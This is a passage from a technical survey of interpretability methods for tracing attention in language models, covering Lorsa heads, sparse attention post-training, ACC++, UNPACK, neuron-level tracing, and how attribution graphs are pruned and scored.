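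Lorsa heads keep high-dimensional queries and keys. Performance dropped significantly when He and colleagues gave queries and keys fewer dimensions, particularly below the number in the original heads. This fits with the trouble Jermyn and colleagues had with one-dimensional query and key features. To save parameters, groups of Lorsa heads share queries and keys, and therefore have the same attention pattern.

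| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Distinct attention patterns per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

With groups of heads sharing queries and keys, a Lorsa layer has eight times as many attention patterns as the original layer. He et al. note that such a group is almost the same as one original head with a sparsity constraint on each output dimension. They still describe the group's members as separate heads because they often do different, though related, things.

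Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features in tests on Pythia-160M. He and colleagues had a language model describe when each head or feature fires, then scored how well the descriptions predicted its activations. They ran 24 comparisons, each using 100 Lorsa heads and 100 features from SAEs of the same size. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties. Scores fell in deeper layers for both methods.

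Lorsa also recovered known types of heads in narrower forms. One Lorsa head for Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its queries respond to the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and its keys respond to a "you" that followed the same token earlier. In the original model, two heads in layer 5 share this behavior almost equally. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads are similarly spread over several original heads.

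On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. He et al. found these heads by switching off each one and measuring the effect on the answer, which is better evidence of a head's role than a plausible label for what it responds to.

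The conference version of the paper, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens. It also reports an early attempt to make every part of a toy transformer sparse, which revealed clean circuits for the whole model.

A replacement layer can be easy to interpret and still misrepresent how the original layer works. Interpretability scores measure whether people or models can predict when a unit fires. Lorsa is trained to reproduce the original layer's output, and two layers can give the same output while attending to different positions. For example, if the name "Sally" appears three times, copying it from the first mention or the last may produce nearly the same vector. He and colleagues show that Lorsa's queries and keys differ from the original ones, as they must to some extent if Lorsa is to separate behaviors that share a head. But on any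 single prompt, a new attention pattern could reveal a hidden part of the original computation or be an artifact of training.

### Complete replacement models

If transcoders replace the MLPs and Lorsa replaces the attention layers, every layer of the model consists of sparse, labeled units. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, calls this a complete replacement model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

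The graph has a new type of node, an active Lorsa head at one position. In a complete replacement model, information can move between positions only through these nodes, which a reader can inspect. Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, needed checkpointing to find out which heads carried an edge. In the Austin example, the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" would become two edges with a Lorsa head between them.

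Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains attention scores in its graphs by listing the features that contributed most to each Lorsa node's attention, both individually and as pairs of a query feature and a key feature. The lists use the same arithmetic as QK attribution, applied to transcoder features and Lorsa heads. They therefore decompose the scores of the Lorsa heads that replace the original heads, rather than the original heads' own scores, which Kamath and colleagues decompose.

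The lists appear in a panel beside the graph. A reader can see that an "opposite" feature made a head attend to "large", but has to combine this with the graph's edges by hand.

Attention nodes also make the graph larger, which makes the problem of size much worse for long inputs. According to its Neuronpedia label, the Lorsa dictionary has about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active at a time. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so there can be 1,792 active Lorsa heads at every token before pruning, in addition to the transcoder features. A 5,000-token trace would have close to nine million.

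Neither the announcement nor the website's description gives a reconstruction error, a typical graph size or a maximum input length. The error matters most, because Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model was a rough approximation of the original even though it replaced only the MLPs, and replacing attention as well introduces errors in a second kind of layer. If researchers add these errors back for a given prompt, the graph needs error nodes for attention layers too, so paths can end at more places. The published example, the prompt about Dallas and Austin, is far too short to show whether this becomes a serious problem.

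### Making the model's own attention sparse

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) keep the attention layers and train the model to use fewer connections. The English graph for the opposite of "large", described earlier, comes from this line of work.

A softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so in a normal model every token receives a little information from every earlier one. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each connection. The gate between positions *i* and *j* is open (1) or closed (0), and the chance that it is open depends on the same query and key that determine the attention score:

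$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The head multiplies each attention weight by its gate. If the weights on three positions are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and only the first gate is open, the head reads the first position with weight 0.80 and gets nothing from the other two.

The training objective is to keep as few gates open as possible without letting the model's predictions get worse than a chosen limit τ:

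$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\left[\,|G_\ell|\,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \le \tau$$

The first expression is the expected number of open gates, added up over all layers. *CE* is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Training enforces the limit with an adjustable multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_\theta\;\left[\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\left[\,|G_\ell|\,\right] + \lambda\,(CE - \tau)\right]$$

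λ shrinks while the loss is below the limit, so training mostly closes gates, and grows when the loss exceeds the limit, until the predictions recover. Draye and colleagues also train the sparse model to match the original's output probabilities, which made training more stable.

They applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Training took 7 and 14 days on one H100.

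| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The increases in loss mean that removing more than 99% of the connections lowered the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by only about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

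Simpler attention led to smaller circuits. On a copying task, it took 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Most of those 9 had a clean induction pattern. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The tasks included picking the right name from a sentence, naming a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function.

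Draye and colleagues then trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and drew attribution graphs. They didn't do this for OLMo because it would have taken too much computing power. To measure how much of an edge a head carries, they calculate the edge's weight with and without the head blocked and take the difference. If blocking the head lowers the weight from 3.0 to 0.6, the head accounts for 2.4. They can do the same for a single query-key pair, which is one head's connection between two positions.

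Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution along an edge. For the edges between "large" and "small", five heads in the sparse model carried the same share of the attribution as more than forty heads in the original.

The time needed to find which connections carried the edges fell from several hours per graph to several minutes, because closed connections contribute exactly zero and can be skipped. Drawing the graph itself requires a number of backward passes that depends on how many features are active, and opening or closing gates doesn't change that number.

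### A substitute or a different model?

Both approaches leave a gap between the model a researcher can read and the model that produced the answer.

A replacement such as Lorsa leaves the original model unchanged, so researchers can run both on the same trace, measure the difference at every layer, and test a hypothesis from the graph by intervening on the original. However, the graph may give a neat explanation of a mechanism that the original doesn't use. Tests of mechanistic faithfulness can catch this, but they take extra work on every graph.

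Learned units may not improve on the ones the model already has. For MLPs, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses 30 prompts to compare graphs built from transcoder features with graphs built from the same number of original neurons. Gemma Scope transcoders had a higher replacement score than the neurons in the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, as Lorsa does with its heads, did not. This result may not carry over to attention, where the evidence for superposition is a good reason to expect learned units to help. The equivalent test for attention would compare graphs built from Lorsa heads with graphs built from the original heads.

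Sparse post-training produces a readable model that is itself a working language model, so its attention needs no substitute. But it may no longer work like the original. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 on two tasks and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. For individual attention connections, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The original also constantly attends to the first token of the text, while the sparse model gave that token almost no attention from layer 5 onward.

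Draye and colleagues say they did not intend to preserve the original circuit and expect the model to reorganize itself. This makes the sparse model a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. If GPT-2 spreads a behavior over forty heads and a retrained GPT-2 can produce it with five, we would learn something about the task but little about the original forty heads. This objection no longer applies if a developer deploys the sparse model, because then the sparse model is the one people want to explain.

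For reasoning models, retraining attention layers to make them traceable would have to preserve the reasoning, and the average loss could hide damage to it. OLMo's loss increase of 0.047 could be spread evenly over all tokens, which would hardly matter. It could also come from an increase of 4.7 on one token in a hundred, which would make the correct token about a hundred times less likely there. If those were the tokens where the model has to look up something from much earlier in its reasoning, long calculations would fail despite the small increase in average loss.

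The sparse model may also fail to explain a trace that the original model has already written. Researchers can run the sparse model over that trace, but the resulting graph would show why the sparse model assigns high probability to the next token, and the original model may have produced that token for different reasons.

### Input lengths

Most of the work on replacing or sparsifying attention used texts far shorter than a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

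| Method | Model | Length in tokens | Work done at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorsa | Pythia-160M | 256 | Training |
| Lorsa | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | Training |
| Sparse post-training | GPT-2 | 64 | Training of the model and its CLT |
| Sparse post-training | OLMo-7B | 512 | Training of the model |
| Sparse post-training | Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | Training, two retrieval tests |

Draye and colleagues call the last experiment preliminary. They trained a dense and a sparse version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama on long texts and tested whether each could find a fact or a passkey hidden in the context. The dense version scored 91.8% on facts and 92.5% on passkeys, and the sparse version scored 91.9% and 92.2%. These results are encouraging evidence that sparse attention can still retrieve information over thousands of tokens. They don't show that the resulting circuits are readable, because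 Draye and colleagues drew no attribution graphs for this model.

The sparse Llama kept about 0.4% of its attention connections, nearly the same share as OLMo, but the number of possible connections grows with the square of the sequence length. If the percentages count only connections to the current and earlier tokens, each head has about one open connection per token in OLMo at 512 tokens and about 16 in Llama at 8,192. To keep long traces as readable as short prompts, the number of connections per token would have to stay constant, which at 8,192 tokens means keeping less than 0.03% of possible connections.

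## Can attention be traced in the original model?

Researchers have to train new transcoders and Lorsa heads for each model, and the resulting graphs contain errors and may describe only these replacement components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that retraining makes it hard to follow a model's circuits during training, and that one concept can split across several learned features. Several recent methods avoid these problems by using the original model's weights and activations.

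### Finding the signals behind one attention weight

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for finding which earlier parts of the model made a head attend from one token to another. It improves on ACC (attention-causal communication), which Franco and Crovella published in 2025.

Like QK attribution, ACC++ starts from the head's score before the softmax. Instead of using SAE features, it applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the head's QK matrix, which breaks the matrix into pairs of directions:

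$$W_{QK} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,u_r v_r^\top, \qquad s = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_q \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_k)$$

Each term is the product of the query's component along one direction, the key's component along the paired direction, and a fixed weight σ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs of directions, which can be computed from the model's weights alone, without further training. Earlier studies found that these directions often line up with meaningful features, but this is not guaranteed.

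ACC++ splits the residual stream at the query into what each earlier component wrote there, and treats each pair of component and direction as a candidate signal. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives 9,216 candidates. Because the attention score is linear in the query, the candidates' contributions add up exactly to the score of each token the head could attend to. The original ACC selected components and directions separately, which gave less precise signals.

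A candidate affects attention only if it raises the chosen token's score more than the scores of competing tokens. Take the earlier example of a head with a score of 4 for token A and 2 for token B, and suppose two signals produce those scores:

| Signal | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

Signal 1 supplies three quarters of A's score, but removing it leaves scores of 1 and −1, and the attention on A stays at 0.88. Removing signal 2 makes both scores 3, so the head splits its attention evenly.

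ACC++ captures this difference with integrated gradients. It scales all the scores together from zero, where attention is even, up to their recorded values, and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way:

$$IG_i = \int_0^1 p_A(t)\left(C_{i,A} - \sum_j C_{i,j}\,p_j(t)\right)dt$$

Here $C_{i,j}$ is candidate *i*'s contribution to token *j*'s score, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token *j* at stage *t*. The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to A with its attention-weighted average contribution to all tokens. The bracket is always zero for signal 1, and signal 2 gets all of the 0.38 by which the attention on A exceeds an even split. Adding up effects along the whole path also avoids the problem that gradients are near zero when attention is concentrated.

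ACC++ then removes candidates in order of rank, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation. ACC++ runs this search once for the query and once for the keys. On the key side, it removes a candidate from all the tokens the head could attend to, since the same component may also raise the scores of competing tokens. The search doesn't always find the smallest set, because it ranks the candidates only once.

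Rotary position encodings complicate the SVD because they make the effective QK matrix depend on the distance between two tokens. The original ACC used a separate matrix for each position. ACC++ instead applies the rotations to the token vectors before they reach the QK matrix, so one SVD per head gives the exact score at any distance. This works only if the query and key weight matrices have full rank and are numerically well behaved, which Franco and colleagues confirmed for their models.

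### From signals to a circuit

To build a circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it traces the signals that made the head attend where it did back to the components that wrote them, then repeats the search for any of those that are attention heads. It computes all of this from activations recorded in one forward pass, without altering the prompt or rerunning the model.

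The result's edges into a head explain why the head attended to a token, but they don't trace where the information it copied came from. This is almost the opposite of the gap in an attribution graph.

The trace also stops at MLPs. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Franco and colleagues found that an MLP in layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B writes a signal at the last token, "is". This signal makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas" for its geographic associations, and the head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. ACC++ doesn't show what caused the MLP to write that signal.

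### Indirect objects in three models

The main experiments use a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". Researchers have studied this task in detail, so there are known circuits to compare the results with.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits in three models. The table gives the average circuit size for each of the two versions of the method, and the share of ACC++ signals that passed an interpretability test.

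| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller circuits agreed with the known ones about as well as the original ACC's did. Removing the signals from the model also affected its performance much more than removing random signals, while hardly changing the residual stream. This is good evidence that ACC++ mostly discards noise.

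In the interpretability test, one language model described each signal based on the texts where the signal was strongest. Another then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those texts better than 20 random ones. A signal passed if the difference was statistically reliable, which is a low bar. The judge's median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2, 65% for Pythia and 60% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier study reported 76% for SAE features. The largest model did worst, which isn't encouraging, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

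Franco and colleagues tested whether a model always solves the task in the same way. They wrote 3,000 prompts in 15 wordings, half of them with the recipient's name first, and compared the circuits by how many edges and directions they shared.

GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names. Pythia's formed more, smaller groups based on the prompt's wording. Gemma's tended to separate by name order, but without a sharp boundary, and several groups mixed both orders and wordings. So circuits varied systematically with the prompt in GPT-2 and Pythia.

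The two GPT-2 families share an important head, which copies the recipient's name to the output. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal for the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the copying head attends to "Kelly". The same signal is strong in code where "y" follows "x" or "2" follows "1". This can't work when the recipient comes first, and the copying head instead relies on more general cues about repeated structures. A list of important heads would not show this difference.

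Franco and colleagues call their signal labels suggestive because a language model generated them. The grouping doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the stronger finding. A reasoning trace may repeat an operation many times in different words, and these results suggest that a circuit found for one instance may not explain the next.

### Attention and MLPs as the same lookup

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace through attention and MLP layers with a single method, UNPACK. It builds on an observation by Geva and colleagues in 2021 that an MLP retrieves information in much the same way as attention does. Both compute

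$$\text{output} = \phi(S)\,U$$

In attention, *S* holds the scores for earlier tokens, φ is the softmax, and *U* holds what the head would copy from each token. In an MLP, *S* holds the inputs to the neurons, φ is the activation function, and *U* holds the vector each neuron writes.

UNPACK begins with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit and passes this credit backward. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the tokens the head attended to. In the best-performing version, each token's share is then split into equal thirds for the components that shaped the query, the key and the value. At an MLP, the credit goes to the neurons and then to the components that activated them. The process repeats until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

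If a group of components has credit *I* to share and component *i* made the contribution $r_i$, it receives

$$I_i = I\,\frac{r_i}{D}, \qquad D = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\; 0.8\sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

For the key's third, $r_i$ is the component's contribution to the attention score. The maximum in *D* prevents extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4, dividing each by their sum would give them 500% and −400% of the credit. The formula gives them 69% and −56%. These numbers are more stable, but they add up to only 14%, so most of the credit is lost at this step.

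UNPACK also handles softmax competition less carefully than ACC++, because it divides up the score of the token the head read without comparing it with other tokens' scores. A component with the same contributions as signal 1 in the earlier example would get three quarters of the key's credit for A, even though it has no effect on where the head attends. The equal thirds are also a convention, not based on any measurement of the model.

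Even so, Chen and colleagues got good results on the indirect-object task. With GPT-2 small, the recipient's name received the most credit in 97 of 100 prompts. When they passed credit only through the keys, that fell to 21. Queries and values therefore carry a lot of the relevant information, but the comparison added both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Almost any method might give the top rank to the name the model copies, so Chen and colleagues also tried a harder test. They measured how much credit the second mention of the giver's name received for predicting that name, which the model should suppress. The second mention scored 7.3, compared with 23.9 for a non-repeated name in the same position. The first mention still scored 22.2. It also scored higher than the second in all five Pythia models they tried, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

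UNPACK can also start from a head inside the model and show whether earlier components affected its query, key or value. In the known GPT-2 circuit, one group of heads changes the queries of the heads that copy names, so that they attend less to the repeated name. UNPACK found this group among the query inputs in every trial, with a median rank of 1. It also recovered the two other connections that Chen and colleagues checked, one through keys and one through values.

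These rankings rely on prior knowledge of the circuit, because each one includes only the pathway already known to contain the connection. When Chen and colleagues pooled the pathways, the expected heads still had median ranks between 2 and 4, but the pooled rankings leave out MLPs and first-layer heads. Chen and colleagues warn that MLPs and early heads accumulate credit just because many paths run through them. On an unfamiliar task, it would be harder to tell which high-ranking components matter.

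### Looking for a feature that researchers can name

ACC++ and UNPACK find signals that researchers then have to interpret. Lee and colleagues instead start with a feature they can name and look for the part of a head's queries and keys that represents it.

For each query *q*, they collect keys that match it on the feature ($k_+$) and keys that don't ($k_-$), keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then compute a contrastive covariance:

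$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

Subtracting cancels out whatever the two kinds of key have in common. An SVD of the difference shows how many dimensions the feature uses and which directions represent it in the queries and in the keys.

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on the synthetic task of finding the one item out of 16 whose two hidden properties matched the query. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. Swapping two items' values in both subspaces moved all of the attention from one item to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties shared dimensions and the method no longer recovered the correct numbers.

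They also gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct prompts about nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A model can find the right box from the word "jam" or from the jam's position in the list. In heads that attended to the right box, position in the list took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

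This technique might show whether the heads that Shan and colleagues studied use the running count or the previous record's content to find the next record. Each possibility would suggest a different set of matching and non-matching keys. Free-form reasoning is harder to study this way, because researchers have to know what to look for and need many examples that are otherwise similar. The method also doesn't show which earlier components wrote the feature.

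### Tracing through neurons

Arora and colleagues replace transcoder features with the MLP's own neurons, which leaves no reconstruction errors. They use the neurons' activations before the MLP's second matrix mixes them together, which makes circuits about 100 times smaller than using the MLP's output. Neurons had looked like a bad choice in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the output.

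They score the neurons with RelP, which runs one backward pass through a linear approximation of the model, fitted to the input. It then multiplies each neuron's gradient by its activation or by the change in its activation between two prompts. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes in their setup and gave worse results.

This was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when every other neuron was held at its average activation. SAE features didn't give smaller circuits. On prompts like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

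This is strong evidence that circuits for simple tasks don't need a trained dictionary. But RelP freezes attention patterns in its backward pass, so it assigns no credit through queries and keys.

The grammar test probably couldn't reveal this problem, even though Arora and colleagues ran it on the original model with its attention working normally. The subject is in the same place in every sentence of a given type, so attention heads given average inputs would probably still attend to the right word. On multiple-choice questions, neuron-level graphs, including those in *ADAG*, would have the same gap as transcoder graphs.

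ACC++ and neuron-level tracing could each explain some of what the other leaves unexplained. Neuron-level attribution could explain what activated an MLP that an ACC++ trace reaches, and ACC++ could explain the attention patterns that RelP takes as given.

### Cost and input length

| Method | Unit of explanation | Treatment of attention | Main cost | Longest input tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC++ | One component's output along one QK direction | Traces causes of attention, including softmax competition | One forward pass, then a search for each attention link | One or two sentences |
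| UNPACK | Model components and the paths between them | Divides credit among query, key and value | One forward pass, then scores for every pair of components | One or two sentences |
| Contrastive covariances | A named feature's subspace in queries and keys | Explains scores but traces no circuit | Thousands of prompts for each type of feature | Short lists |
| Neuron-level tracing | MLP neurons | Holds patterns constant | One forward and one backward pass | Single sentences |

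A single forward pass over a long trace takes little compute, but the analysis that follows may take a lot. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 directions per head, ACC++ has about 131,000 candidate signals for a head in the last layer. Storing their contributions to 5,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB for one side of one attention link. A GPU can hold that much, but a circuit may contain many links.

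The threshold could cause more trouble. Franco and colleagues set it at 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. At 2.5 times, the threshold is 0.125 for 20 tokens but only 0.0005 for 5,000. In the longer case, as many as 2,000 tokens could exceed it for a single head, and ACC++ might have to explain each of those links separately. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of links but could miss causes spread thinly across many tokens. Franco and colleagues chose the range from the attention patterns in their short prompts and say its effect in other settings is unclear.

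UNPACK has a similar problem because the number of paths multiplies at every layer. Chen and colleagues drop the weakest paths and store at most 2,000 for each starting component. They calculate the total credit for each token separately, without dropping any paths, so these totals may be more reliable than the list of paths on a long trace. The totals would show which earlier tokens received credit, but not how the model used them.

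## How can a graph be pruned, or never built in full?

UNPACK limits the size of its output by dropping the weakest paths. Transcoder graphs also need to be limited in size, either after or during construction. Standard pruning computes the whole graph and then deletes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. Adaptive construction traces back only from nodes that already look important, so it never builds most of the graph.

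### The standard pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes using the matrices from the discussion of graph size: *A*, which holds the normalized absolute edge weights, and $B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$, which sums influence over all paths. Both have a row for each target and a column for each source. Pruning then takes three steps:

1. Average the rows of *B* that belong to the logits, weighting each by the logit's probability $p_l$. The influence of node *s* is then $I_s = \sum_l p_l B_{l,s}$.
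2. Keep the highest-ranked nodes until they hold about 80% of the total influence.
3. Recompute *A* and the influence scores for the surviving nodes, score each edge by $A_{t,s} I_t$, and keep the highest-ranked edges until they hold about 98% of the total.

In the last step, a logit's score is its probability. An edge therefore ranks highly if it supplies much of the input to an important node.

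Ameisen and colleagues' prose description matches the steps above, but their pseudocode multiplies *B* by the logit weights from the other side. As written, the pseudocode gives every node a score of zero, because it measures influence coming out of the logits, which have no outgoing edges.

In this example with invented numbers, a logit receives 6 from feature f1, −2 from feature f2 and 2 from an error node. Feature f1 receives 3 from token x1 and 1 from f2, and f2's only input is token x2. After normalization, the logit's inputs are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and f1's inputs are 0.75 and 0.25.

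| Node | Sum over paths to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| x1 | 0.75 × 0.6 | 0.45 |
| f2 | 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.35 |
| x2 | 1 × 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Error node | 0.2 | 0.20 |

These numbers can be understood through a random walk backward from the logit. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs, chosen at random with probabilities given by the normalized weights, and it stops at a token or an error node. A node's influence is the chance that the walk passes through it. The scores add up to 1.95 because that is the average number of steps in a walk.

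The first three nodes in the table hold 72% of the total and the first four hold 90%, so an 80% threshold keeps four nodes and drops the error node. The remaining graph looks complete, although a fifth of the logit's input is missing. *DifFRACT* avoids this by keeping every error node when it prunes. A 98% threshold keeps all five remaining edges, while a 90% threshold would drop the edge from f2 to f1.

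Influence is a reasonable basis for pruning, at least while attention patterns stay fixed. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted this change better than the feature's direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

### Replacement and completeness scores

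The replacement score is the total influence of the input tokens, which is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 in the example. It equals the chance that the backward walk reaches an input token instead of ending at an error node.

The completeness score gives credit for each step. For every logit and feature *t*, it takes the share $e_t$ of the input that comes from error nodes, and weights it by how much that node matters:

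$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

In the example, the logit has weight 1 and gets 80% of its input from features. Feature f1 has weight 0.60, f2 has weight 0.35, and neither gets any input from error nodes. The score is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.35) / 1.95, or about 0.90. This is the share of steps in the walk that don't lead to an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the damage from pruning by counting every removed node as an error. Removing f2 and x2 from the example would lower the replacement score to 0.45 but completeness only to 0.66, because the logit would still get most of its input from f1, and f1 most of its input from x1.

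They give the following figures for a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, and removing another 28 lowers it by a further 0.12. On average, each node in the second group reduces completeness more than four times as much as each node in the first. A graph of 55 nodes is easy to read, but even on this very short prompt, 30% of the weighted input comes from errors or deleted nodes.

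It isn't clear how these scores behave on long inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measures both on unpruned graphs from 300 conversations of two, four and six turns. It leaves for future work the hypothesis that token embeddings may supply a smaller share of the influence in longer contexts. Until someone tests this, a lower replacement score on a longer text doesn't necessarily mean the features are worse.

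### How arbitrary are the thresholds?

Ameisen and colleagues chose their pruning thresholds, 0.8 and 0.98, by hand to keep important paths while making graphs small enough to interpret, and they call the values arbitrary. A packaged fork of *circuit-tracer*, documented in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, uses the same values by default. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) sets the node threshold at 0.95 instead, which typically leaves 200 to 700 of a graph's 600 to 5,000 features.

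The same thresholds can also prune graphs by very different amounts. In *DifFRACT*'s graphs of image models, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98 cut the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10, compared with about 10 and 500 in language models. This pruning raised the relative error of the attributions by about 4 percentage points. A threshold fixes how much influence is kept, so the size of the pruned graph depends on how concentrated the influence is.

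*DifFRACT* applies its thresholds separately to nodes from the image and nodes from the text. Researchers could similarly set one threshold for the question and one for each stretch of a reasoning trace. This would stop recent text from crowding out everything earlier, but it would also keep some nodes that hardly affect the answer.

*CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph under many settings and checks which edges survive. With *n* settings, the stability of an edge *e* is

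$$s(e) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right]$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that setting *b* keeps. An edge that survives three of the four thresholds in the table above has a stability of 0.75. The score is useful for spotting conclusions that depend on one choice of threshold. It doesn't protect against problems with the ranking itself, because a node that a strict threshold keeps will also survive a looser one. To a large extent, a stable edge is simply one with a high influence score. *CIRCUS* likewise limits its claim to robustness across the chosen settings and offers no statistical guarantee about false discoveries.

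### Tracing only from important nodes

Pruning a finished graph makes it easier to read but doesn't reduce the computation needed to build it. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph adaptively. They first compute the edges into the logits, then estimate the influence of every node those edges lead to. They compute the edges into the most influential untraced nodes, update the estimates, and repeat until they have traced a set number of nodes. They treat any untraced node as an error.

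In the earlier example, the first round finds f1 with influence 0.6 and f2 with 0.2. The second round traces f1, finds x1, and raises the estimate for f2 to 0.35. If the search stopped there, it would miss x2, and the apparent replacement score would be 0.45 instead of 0.80.

In a 5,000-token trace with 500,000 active features, tracing only 7,500 features, the default limit in the packaged fork, would take 1.5% as many backward passes as tracing all of them. Those 7,500 rows of the matrix would take up 15 GB instead of a terabyte. The transcoders would still have to process every token, though, and each backward pass would still cover all the text before its target.

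The estimates can only rise as the search continues, since tracing another node adds paths and never removes any. No node can gain more than the total influence of all the untraced features, which was 0.35 after the second round in the example. If a search over a long trace ended with 0.05 on untraced features, we could be fairly confident that it had found the important nodes, but with 0.6 the main cause could still be missing.

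The search is most likely to miss a cause that acts through many weak intermediates. Suppose ten strong features each supply 5% of the logit's input and a hundred weak ones each supply 0.5%. A feature for the overall plan, active much earlier in the trace, supplies 80% of the input to each weak feature. Its influence on the logit is 0.40, eight times that of any strong feature, but the search's estimate of that influence rises by only 0.004 with each weak feature it traces. If the strong features have many inputs with an influence above 0.005, the search will trace those first and may reach its limit before it gets to the weak features, missing the plan feature that full construction would rank first.

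Adaptive construction also has to start again for a different output token, although it can reuse any feature-to-feature edges it has already computed.

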